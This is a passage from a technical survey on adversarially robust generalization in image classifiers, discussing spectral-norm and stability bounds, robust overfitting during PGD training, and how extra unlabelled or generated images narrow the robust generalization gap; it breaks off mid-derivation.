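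The strongest predictors in the study are measures of how well the network fits its training set. The average loss on attacked training images has $\tau=-0.78$, so a lower training loss goes with a larger gap. Robust training accuracy reached 100%, while robust test accuracy never exceeded 65%. A network that fits the attacked training images almost perfectly must therefore have a gap of at least about 35 points. Any measure that increases as the network fits its training set better will therefore correlate with the gap, whether or not it has anything to do with generalization.

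A flatness measure from the PAC-Bayesian literature behind the spectral bound predicts the gap better than the spectral norms do. It depends on how much random noise in the weights the network tolerates, and it has $\tau=0.59$ when Kim and colleagues compute it on attacked images. The spectral bound estimates this tolerance from the norms alone, which seems to lose most of the information. Results for flatness are mixed overall. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that networks whose robust loss changes little when the weights change generalize better under attack. Kim and colleagues found only weak correlations for most flatness measures, and sometimes smaller gaps for sharper minima. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) describes finding a reliable measure as a challenging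 task.

The same problem occurs in ordinary training. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures in 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. None reliably predicted whether generalization would improve or worsen in every setting, though some did in most settings.

### Small sensitivity near the data, large norms overall

The larger norms after adversarial training seem to contradict a result by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. They show that adversarial training restrains an operator norm (the spectral norm, for Euclidean length).

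The matrix in their result is not a weight matrix. A ReLU network is linear in any region where no unit switches on or off. Around an input $x$, its output is therefore $f(x+\delta)=f(x)+J(x)\,\delta$ with

$$J(x)=W_L\,S_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots S_1(x)\,W_1 ,$$

where $S_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer $i$ and a 0 for each inactive one. Within this region, an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move the scores by at most $\varepsilon\|J(x)\|_2$. Training that penalizes the largest such movement therefore penalizes the spectral norm of $J(x)$ at each training input.

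PGD finds the worst direction the way power iteration does. The gradient of $\|J\delta\|_2$ with respect to $\delta$ is $J^\top J\delta/\|J\delta\|_2$. If the attack takes a very long step along this gradient and then projects back to length $\varepsilon$, only the direction $J^\top J\delta$ remains, which is one round of power iteration on $J$. Roth and colleagues prove the equivalence for general $\ell_p$ attacks and a penalty on the difference between the scores of clean and perturbed inputs. The usual adversarial training with cross-entropy loss only approximately has this form.

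The norm of $J(x)$ is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, but it can be much smaller. For example, a two-layer linear network whose layers are both the $2\times 2$ identity matrix has $\|J\|_2=1$ and $\Phi=4$. Suppose instead that the first layer is diagonal with entries 8 and 0.1, and the second is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 8. Each layer strongly stretches a direction that the other shrinks, so $\|J\|_2$ is only 0.8, but the product of the spectral norms is 64 and $\Phi$ is about 8,200. The second network's output is less sensitive to its input, but its spectral complexity is about two thousand times larger.

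The path norm does not have this problem. It falls from 1.41 to 1.13 between the two networks because it measures both layers together. This may be one reason it predicts the gap better than the product of spectral norms does in the study by Kim and colleagues.

A network can also be flat near its training images and steep elsewhere. The ramp that can replace rounding in the Bernoulli model is an example. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, it has slope 0 around $-1$ and $+1$ and slope 2 in between. A straight line through the same two points has slope 1 everywhere, so it is more sensitive at the data even though its largest slope is half the ramp's.

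This matters for the gap because test images do not lie exactly where the network has become flat. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) bounds the robust generalization gap by the flatness of the loss over the whole data distribution. It argues that adversarial training makes the loss flat locally, by memorizing the training data robustly, but not globally. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that networks that were smoother around the training images tended to have larger gaps, with $\tau=-0.23$ for a local Lipschitz measure and $-0.45$ for the change in predicted probabilities under attack. The two findings are therefore compatible, because adversarial training lowers the sensitivity at the training images while the weight norms and the sensitivity elsewhere can both grow.

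### What a correlation leaves open

In the VGG experiments, task difficulty could explain both the norms and the gap. CIFAR-100 is harder than MNIST, and attacked images are harder to fit than clean ones. If harder tasks need larger weights, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, and more samples, as the theorems on sample size imply, then norms and gaps would grow together even if the norms had no effect on generalization. Ranking the three data sets by ordinary test error would give the same order as ranking them by the bound.

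The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training has a similar weakness. Any quantity that differs between the two methods, such as the running time, would rank them correctly. The study by Kim and colleagues is a harder test because it varies many training choices independently, and there the spectral norms fail to rank the networks correctly.

*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) proposes another check. Modest changes to the network size, optimizer or stopping time barely affect a deep network's test accuracy, so a measure that captures the causes of good generalization should be equally stable. The product of norms is likely to do poorly on this check. If a different learning rate raises every layer's spectral norm by 10%, the product for a 19-layer network grows about sixfold, whether or not the accuracy changes.

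Experiments that change the weight norms directly, as spectral normalization does, give better evidence of causation than correlations do. But capping the norms also changes how well the network fits the training images, which in turn changes the generalization gap.

### Vacuous bounds and uniform convergence

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter argued that improved proofs may still be unable to bring the bounds down to the measured gaps if they rely on uniform convergence, as these bounds do. A uniform convergence bound holds for all networks in some class at once. The argument applies even when the class contains only the networks that training produces from typical samples.

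The counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a part that carries the class signal and a long part of random noise. After training on $n$ samples, the classifier has learned the signal and memorized the noise of each training input. Suppose the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class, and the memorized noise adds 32 on the training inputs. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the memorized noise, so if it has $1000n$ dimensions, it typically changes the score by only about 1. The signal is four times as large, so the classifier is almost always right on new inputs.

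Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set gives a set that is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the trained classifier gets every input in the reversed set wrong, since the score is now $4-32=-28$. The classifier and the reversed set are both typical, so a uniform bound must hold for them too. The classifier's error on the reversed set is 100% and its true error is close to zero, so the bound must be at least close to 1, even though the classifier generalizes almost perfectly.

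Nagarajan and Kolter show that the argument also covers PAC-Bayesian bounds that, like the spectral bounds, have been converted to apply to a network without noise. In their experiments on MNIST, several norm-based bounds increased with the number of training samples $n$ while the test error fell, because the norms grew too fast for the factor $1/\sqrt n$ to compensate.

Defenders of norm-based bounds can reply that the counterexample uses a constructed distribution and does not prove that photographs behave this way. Adversarial training is also an easier case for uniform convergence than the counterexample. If the true gap is 59 points, a bound of 1 overstates it by less than a factor of two, so uniform convergence could in principle come close. But the existing spectral bounds on CIFAR-10 are still too large by more than ten orders of magnitude, and a bound of 1 would not show which training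 method generalizes better.

Xiao and colleagues (2023) mention a PAC-Bayesian bound by Mustafa and colleagues that is non-vacuous under adversarial corruption. The bound applies to stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random, so its proof does not need the step that converts a statement about noisy weights into one about a single fixed network. That step introduces the product of norms in the spectral proof.

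A norm could also predict the gap empirically, without a proof that turns it into a useful guarantee. Such a relationship is useful only if it holds across architectures and training recipes, and so far the one between the product of spectral norms and the gap has not.

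## Robust overfitting during training and the role of weight norms

The norm measurements on VGG networks describe the weights at the end of training. Robust overfitting occurs during training, when robust test accuracy falls with continued adversarial training while robust training accuracy still rises. The robust generalization gap can also grow without robust overfitting. Suppose that between two epochs (passes through the training set) robust accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on the training images and falls from 55% to 50% on the test images. The gap grows from 5 points to 40, but the falling test accuracy accounts for only 5 of the 35 added points. If test accuracy had stayed at 55%, the gap would still have reached 35 points. Preventing the fall in test accuracy can therefore leave most of the gap in place.

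### The late fall in robust accuracy

Rice, Wong and Kolter documented robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD of size 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first of these cuts, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

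They found the same pattern on four data sets. The table gives robust test errors under PGD, with the final value averaged over the last five epochs. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks have size 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet), and the $\ell_2$ attacks have size 128/255, except on ImageNet, where the paper gives conflicting sizes.

| Data set | Attack | Lowest error during training | Final error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
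| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet figures are the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training published networks, and the final $\ell_\infty$ error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points.

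The learning-rate cut affects when robust accuracy falls but isn't necessary for the fall. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, robust test error under $\ell_2$ attacks began to rise after the ninth epoch, long before any cut. On CIFAR-10, smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but the error still rose, and its lowest value was higher than with the sudden cut. Robust accuracy also fell with one-step FGSM training and with TRADES, which adds a penalty for predicting differently on clean and attacked images.

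Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on a one-step attack loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, even on its training images. Running a stronger attack on the training set is therefore enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires new images, because the network keeps improving on the training set under the same attack.

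### Early stopping and penalties on the weights

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained an 18-layer ResNet on the rest, and chose the epoch with the lowest robust error on the held-out images. The network from that epoch had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when the epoch was chosen on the test set.

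Early stopping also changes earlier comparisons between training methods. TRADES reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a clear advance on PGD training. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% on the same architecture against the same attack. The published TRADES figure also came from an early checkpoint, and the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end.

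The same doubt applies to the spectral normalization experiments of Farnia and colleagues, who did not compare with early stopping. Their cap raised robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.0 points on average, about as much as the wide ResNet lost by training too long. The uncapped networks had fitted their attacked training images almost completely and may have been well past their best epoch, so stopping them earlier might have recovered some or all of the difference.

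Rice and colleagues also tuned several regularizers on the 18-layer ResNet, including cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Method, at its best setting | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
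| Weight decay | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

The error with weight decay is 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in the appendix, but early stopping gives a lower error than either. Combining early stopping with weight decay or the other methods gave almost no further improvement. Only extra unlabelled images lowered the best error substantially.

Of the four strengths of the $\ell_1$ penalty, the two weaker ones left clear robust overfitting. The two stronger ones removed it, and the training and test curves coincided, but the network fitted even the training images poorly. Weight decay behaved the same way, as it did in the VGG experiments of Xiao and colleagues.

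The Rademacher bounds favour $\ell_1$ norms when the attack is $\ell_\infty$, but on CIFAR-10 the $\ell_1$ penalty had the worst best-epoch error in the table. This is not an exact test of the bounds, because the penalty sums all absolute weights, while the deep bound uses the largest row sum of each layer.

Width also complicates explanations based on complexity. Doubling the width of the wide ResNet lowered the best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Longer training and a wider network both make it easier to fit the training set, but only longer training raised robust test error.

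### Why the spectral bound cannot date the fall

The PAC-Bayesian bound that Xiao and colleagues proved in 2023 is the theoretical framework for *S2O* (2026), a training method based on the statistics of the weights. The bound has no term for training time, but it holds for all weights at once, so it remains valid when evaluated after every epoch. Only the spectral complexity $\Phi$, the margin $\gamma$ and the training error $\hat R_\gamma$ change during training. For the bound to explain robust overfitting, $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ would have to start growing at about the epoch where the robust test error starts to rise. One cannot tell from the ratio's value at the final weights when it grew, or whether it grew at all after the best epoch.

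Even a curve of the bound over all epochs would be hard to interpret. For the adversarially trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the bound is about $6\times10^{10}$, so an increase of one part in ten billion in the penalty outweighs a fall in the training error from 1 to 0. The bound is therefore lowest at the epoch where $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ is smallest, however badly the network fits its training set then.

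Norm growth alone cannot explain why a network improves on clean images while getting worse on attacked ones. In the CIFAR-10 run with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% after the best epoch, while the robust error rose by 8.2 points. $\Phi$ appears in both the ordinary and the robust bound, so larger weight norms would loosen both by the same factor. The explanation would also need robust margins to shrink relative to the norms while clean margins do not.

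### Stability bounds

Stability bounds include the training time. Suppose we train a network twice with the same random choices, on two data sets that differ in a single example. If the expected difference between the two networks' losses is at most ε on every input, the expected generalization gap is also at most ε, because replacing a training example with a new one then has little effect on the loss.

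Suppose ordinary training is run on two data sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one example. Suppose also that the loss is convex in the weights and changes by at most $\rho$ per unit change in the weights, and that its gradient changes smoothly. If the learning rate $a$ is small enough, a step on a shared example does not move the two sets of weights apart. A step on the example that differs, which comes up about once in $n$ steps, adds at most $2a\rho$ to the distance between them. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2a\rho T/n$, so it grows slowly when $n$ is large.

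Under attack, shared examples push the weights apart too. In the earlier example of the cat image, a tiny change in the weights switched the attacker from "dog" to "fox". The loss barely changes when that happens, but its gradient can jump, because the two networks now learn from different images. The two perturbations can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $s_x$ per unit change in the input, every step can add $2as_x\varepsilon$ to the distance. This gives the result of Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*:

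$$\text{expected gap in robust loss}\ \le\ 2\rho\,aT\Big(s_x\,\varepsilon+\frac{\rho}{n}\Big).$$

The bound reduces to the known bound for ordinary training when $\varepsilon=0$. With $\rho=s_x=1$, $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $n=50{,}000$, the attack term is 1,500 times the ordinary term.

In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, traced the poorer stability to the same jumps, which make the adversarial loss non-differentiable. Their bound on the distance between the weights has a term of order $\rho\,a\sqrt T$, while the newer bound has $s_x\varepsilon\,aT$. Xiao and colleagues object that the older term is the same for every attack size, even one close to zero, where adversarial training hardly differs from ordinary training. But the older term grows more slowly with $T$. Ignoring constants, the older bound becomes smaller after about 1,100 steps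 for the values above, or nearly three epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images.

To derive a best stopping time, Xiao and colleagues add the error from incomplete training, which shrinks as $T$ grows. If $d_0$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, the sum is smallest at

$$T^*=\frac{d_0}{a\sqrt{2\rho\,s_x\,\varepsilon+2\rho^2/n}} .$$

With the same values, ordinary training could continue almost 40 times longer than adversarial training before the bound starts to rise. This may be one reason why robust overfitting is so prominent when ordinary overfitting is rare. In the same analysis, averaging the weights over the whole run halves the generalization term, which is consistent with the success of weight averaging against robust overfitting in practice.

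Later papers extend the approach. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, include the data distribution in the bound, so it also reflects training data that someone has tampered with. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study training on several computers that hold separate data and average their weights with their neighbours'. For convex losses, they obtain the formula above with $n$ equal to the total number of samples in the network. In their tests with logistic regression on synthetic data, using ten computers with ten samples each, the robust gap grew with both $\varepsilon$ and $T$. The gap was also smaller when all the computers were connected, which the bound does not predict because it does not depend on how the computers are connected.

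### The stability bounds against the training curves

Deep networks violate the assumptions of these theorems because their loss is not convex in the weights and ReLU is not smooth. Xiao and colleagues prove a version for non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to $1/t$ from the first step. To show that the attack term is real, they also prove that for some losses the distance between the two sets of weights grows at least as fast as $s_x\varepsilon\,a\sqrt T$. These losses are specially constructed, however, and a large distance between weights does not imply a large generalization gap. The upper bound's attack term also does not shrink with $n$, although extra data help in practice.

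The experiments partly support this. Xiao and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 2 to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Robust test accuracy fell faster for larger attacks. The fall was roughly proportional to $T$ for the smallest attack and closer to $\sqrt T$ for large ones. The two upper bounds together would produce this pattern, since the $\sqrt T$ bound becomes the smaller one later when $\varepsilon$ is smaller, but Xiao and colleagues leave the relation open.

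Under the usual learning-rate schedule, the bound does not match the timing of robust overfitting. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With 100 epochs at 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, about 95% of that sum accumulates before the first cut. After the cut, the bound should grow ten times more slowly per step, yet robust test accuracy starts to fall then. The lower learning rate lets the network fit its training images much more closely, and the stability term does not capture this.

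The dependence on attack size also breaks down beyond the common range. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that robust test accuracy fell by 5.3 points from the best to the last epoch at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, by 4.6 at 12/255, and by 3.2 at 16/255. The bound only increases with $\varepsilon$. (An upper bound that increases does not strictly require the gap to increase, but then the bound no longer explains the pattern either.)

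A different stability analysis, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attributes robust overfitting under PGD training to the sign function in the attack. An $\ell_\infty$ PGD step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small change that moves an entry across zero reverses the full step for that pixel. If this were the main cause, robust overfitting should be smaller under $\ell_2$ attacks, which do not use signs. In the results of Rice and colleagues, it is clearly smaller on SVHN and CIFAR-10, only slightly smaller on CIFAR-100, and larger on ImageNet. The smaller overfitting might also just reflect weaker attacks, since the $\ell_2$ attacks had a size of 128/255, or about 0.5, while an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74.

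### Sharp minima, soft labels and memorization

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020 that robust overfitting occurs because the loss surface is too sharp, meaning that small changes in the weights raise the robust loss a lot. Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, searches for weight changes that increase the loss and trains the network to withstand them as well as the perturbed inputs. PAC-Bayesian bounds are also tighter for networks that tolerate changes in their weights, but weight perturbation improves this tolerance directly on the training images instead of through the norms. Its success would therefore support the general PAC-Bayesian picture without implying that the spectral norms are what matters. It would also leave the cause of robust overfitting open, since sharpness could develop because the network memorizes images.

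In 2021, Chen, Zhang and three co-authors reported in *Robust overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* that softer training targets help. In knowledge distillation, the network learns partly from the class probabilities of an already trained network, instead of only from labels that give one class probability 1. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with these softer targets.

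Soft labels are plausibly connected to weight norms. With an ordinary label, increasing the correct class's lead over the others always lowers the loss, and an uncapped network can do this by growing its weights. If the label instead gives 0.9 to the correct class and spreads 0.1 evenly over nine others, the loss is lowest when the correct score leads by $\ln 81\approx4.4$, and scaling the scores up further raises it. A spectral cap also limits the scores, but it does so by restricting the weights, while the loss still favors larger scores. It is therefore reasonable to expect some of the same benefit from a cap, though this argument rests only on the form of the loss.

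Two papers from 2022 examine the role of training examples in robust overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang relate it to label noise. Correctly labelled photographs can also produce this noise, because an attacked image keeps its original label even when the attack has removed much of the evidence for it. Yu and colleagues trace robust overfitting to subsets of the attacked examples, distinguished by their loss. More and colleagues describe Yu's remedy as a change to training that counteracts those subsets. Lin's 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, extends the memorization view, reporting that networks over-memorize particular training patterns in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting.

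Of the explanations for robust overfitting, memorization gives the most reason to expect a spectral cap to help, because the cap used by Farnia and colleagues made random labels much harder to fit. If the late phase of adversarial training consists largely of memorizing hard or effectively mislabelled images, a well-chosen cap should reduce that memorization. But the random-label experiment does not show that the images memorized late in ordinary CIFAR-10 training are hard or mislabelled in this way.

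### The loss of shared features

Wei and colleagues propose that networks first learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later discard them. Shared features help rule out other classes, since wheels distinguish a car from any animal. But they also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car, which the loss penalizes. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying on features that belong to a single class.

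To measure this, they multiply each feature in the last hidden layer by its weight for a class and average the results over attacked test images of that class. They then compare the resulting vectors between classes and add up the positive similarities. A larger sum means that the network relies more on shared features. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the sum developed together with robust accuracy:

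| Attack size | Similarity at epoch 10 | Similarity, best → last epoch | Robust test accuracy, best → last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 → 9.0 | 47.8% → 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 → 8.7 | 38.7% → 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 → 8.4 | 31.3% → 28.1% |

Wei and colleagues argue that robust overfitting weakens above 8/255 because the network learns fewer shared features under strong attacks and so has fewer to lose. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the best and last epochs hardly differed. The similarity also fell late in training with $\ell_2$ attacks, on CIFAR-100, and in a vision transformer, but it did not drop much with knowledge distillation.

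They also analyse a toy problem with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A linear classifier puts weight $w_1$ on a class's own feature and $w_2$ on its shared ones. Above a certain attack size, adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero, although any positive $w_2$ up to $w_1$ would make a correct prediction under attack more likely. Softer labels raise that threshold. Minimizing a robust training loss can therefore discard useful features, but the solution here depends on attack size, not training time, so the toy problem does not reproduce the late fall in robust test accuracy.

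The measurements on real networks are correlations. Knowledge distillation changes the labels as well as the features, so it cannot isolate the effect of the features. The explanation also has no obvious link to weight norms. In the toy problem, the classifier stops using the shared features by setting their weights to zero, which an upper limit on the norms would not prevent.

### Where a spectral cap could act

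The stability bound links spectral norms to the timing of robust overfitting most directly, through the constant $s_x$. In a linear network with several layers, the gradient with respect to one layer's weights contains the product of all the other layers, so it changes with the input at a rate of up to the product of their spectral norms. Without a limit on the weights, no finite $s_x$ covers all networks that training might reach, so the theorem's assumption fails. With ten layers, capping each layer's spectral norm at 1.6 limits this product to about 69, and capping it at 1 limits the product to 1. Smooth activations allow a similar argument, with additional terms. A smaller $s_x$ moves the stopping time $T^*$ later, so the theory implies that a cap should delay robust overfitting. Xiao and colleagues suggest lowering $s_x$ with smoother losses or activations, or with a penalty on its local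 value.

The experiments described here do not test that prediction. Rice and colleagues tracked errors through training but not norms. Xiao and colleagues measured norms on VGG networks at the end of 200 epochs, so their measurements do not separate any growth before the best epoch from any growth after it. In ordinary training, Bartlett and colleagues saw the product of spectral norms keep rising after the test error had levelled off. If adversarial training behaves similarly, norms and robust test error would rise together late in training even if the norms had no effect on the error. Lin plots the singular values of convolution kernels before, during and after catastrophic overfitting in one-step training. Testing the prediction would need the same kind of record for the slow decline in robust accuracy under PGD training.

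Varying weight decay is the closest thing to an experiment on the norms during training. In the sweep by Rice and colleagues, the best epoch with tuned weight decay was only 0.3 points better than the best epoch of the early-stopping run, and the final error was still at least 5 points worse than the best error in the same run. Moderately shrinking the weights therefore did not prevent robust overfitting and barely improved the best result. However, weight decay limits the Frobenius norms, so a layer can keep a large spectral norm while its other singular values shrink.

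Farnia and colleagues' results contain one hint that a spectral cap does more than stop the network from fitting its training images too closely. For the ResNet trained against $\ell_2$ PGM, the capped network fitted every attacked training image and still had robust test accuracy 6 percentage points higher than the uncapped one. A cap that worked only by holding back the late phase of training should have lowered the training accuracy. But these accuracies come from a single point in training, so they are compatible with a higher peak in robust test accuracy, a smaller fall after the same peak, or a later peak.

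## Experiments that add training data

Extra images were the only remedy Rice and colleagues tried against robust overfitting that clearly lowered the best robust error. Both the theorems on sample size and the norm-based bounds predict that extra data should help. The penalty in the norm-based bounds is proportional to $\sqrt\Phi/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, so if $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ stays the same, a hundred times more data should make the gap ten times smaller. A gap of 50 points at 50,000 images would then be 5 points at 5 million.

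### Varying the size of the training set

Schmidt and colleagues drew nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained networks on them against $\ell_\infty$ PGD. They then attacked each network with 20-step PGD at several sizes. For each subset and attack size, they plotted the best accuracy reached by any training setting, to estimate the best accuracy achievable with that much data.

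On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. SVHN, with more than 600,000 images, was large enough to show both curves levelling off, and clean accuracy did so with far fewer images than robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 was too small to show this. The plots show test accuracy, so readers can see how many images robustness takes but not how the generalization gap changes.

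### Unlabelled photographs

Collecting images is much cheaper than labelling them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that in the Gaussian model the extra samples do not need labels. A classifier learned from a few labelled inputs first guesses a label for each unlabelled one. If it is right two-thirds of the time, the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, is about $(\tfrac23-\tfrac13)\,\theta^*=\tfrac13\theta^*$ plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so the factor $\tfrac13$ does not change them. The theorem's constants require 72 times as many inputs as the version with true labels, but the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $D$ is the same.

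Zhai, Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the same time in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). They split the robust error into the error on clean inputs and the instability of the prediction under attack, and only the first requires labels to measure. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

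For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They removed near-copies of the test images, trained a classifier to recognize the ten classes, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class. They labelled these 500,000 images with an ordinarily trained network, then used TRADES to train a wide ResNet on them and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

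The network trained with the extra images had 62.5% robust test accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Without the extra images, the same architecture overfitted late in training, and early stopping gave it 54.1%. The extra images added about 8 points over this early-stopped baseline and removed the late drop in robust accuracy. In Farnia and colleagues' experiments, capping spectral norms gained about as much, but the baselines were trained without early stopping.

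SVHN provides a cleaner test because its extra images come with true labels. With 73,000 training images, robust accuracy against PGD attacks of size 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with guessed labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding the same images with true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain was possible without the true labels.

Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000, and thought the benefit would probably level off near 500,000 with their network and computing budget. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 gave a gain of 1.83 points, but that taking more images from the collection brings in more that belong to none of the ten classes, which limits the supply of useful real images.

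### Generated images

Image generators can supply more training data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, and it can produce as many images as needed. Two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues), describe robust classifiers trained on such images. In the second paper, the generators were trained only on the original training set.

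*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the older diffusion model with a newer one whose images are statistically closer to real ones, and kept almost everything else the same. The table compares wide ResNets with 267 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained the last three, and the others come from the 2020 and 2021 papers. All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. The last column shows a 50-point gap scaled by $1/\sqrt n$, counting each generated image as a fresh sample.

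| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | Gap under the $1/\sqrt n$ law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 74.5% | 50 points |
| 1 million, older generator | 88.5% | 64.2% | 80.4% | 10.9 points |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.7% | 66.1% | – | 1.1 points |
| 1 million, newer generator | 92.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% | 10.9 points |
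| 5 million, newer generator | 92.6% | 67.9% | – | 5.0 points |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 1.6 points |

The clean accuracies are for the networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Five million images from the newer generator helped more than 100 million from the older one, so image quality mattered more than quantity. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the networks with more images also trained for longer.

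Extra data also narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinarily trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, compared with 96.0% for an ordinarily trained wide ResNet from Carmon and colleagues. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* had shown that extra data does not always narrow this gap.

### The measured gap and the 1/√n law

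The gap depends on training accuracy as well as test accuracy. In their 2026 paper on Rademacher complexity, Xiao and colleagues report robust accuracy of around 80% on training data and about 60% on test data for the methods of 2020 and 2021, a gap of about 20 points. The network in the classic example had 96% and 47%, a gap of 49 points. The gap therefore shrank by about 29 points, 13 from higher test accuracy and 16 from lower training accuracy. Spectral normalization narrowed the gap in much the same way.

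A gap of 20 points is larger than the law's predictions of about 15 points with 500,000 extra images and about 11 with a million. By the same law, 20 points corresponds to about 310,000 fresh images in total, so each extra image was worth roughly a quarter to a half of a fresh one. This estimate is crude because Xiao and colleagues give round figures and the newer networks also differ in architecture and training recipe.

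The law could still hold for the larger training sets. With 50 million generated images, a gap of 1.6 points would mean a robust training accuracy of about 72%, which is quite possible for a network that can no longer memorize its training set. But the robust test error of about 29% would then be only slightly higher than the training error, so a theory of the gap would explain little of it.

The $1/\sqrt n$ law also assumes that $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ does not change with $n$. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, the norms grew with $n$. If $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ grows in adversarial training too, the bounds predict that the generalization gap shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, or not at all.

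### Why generated images are not fresh samples

Every bound on the gap assumes independent samples from the distribution that also produces the test images. A generator trained on the original 50,000 images samples from its own distribution $Q$ instead of the true distribution $P$. Let $d(P,Q)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. "The attack succeeds" is such an event, so a network's robust error under $P$ exceeds its robust error under $Q$ by at most $d(P,Q)$. For $m$ generated images and a fixed generator, this gives, with high probability,

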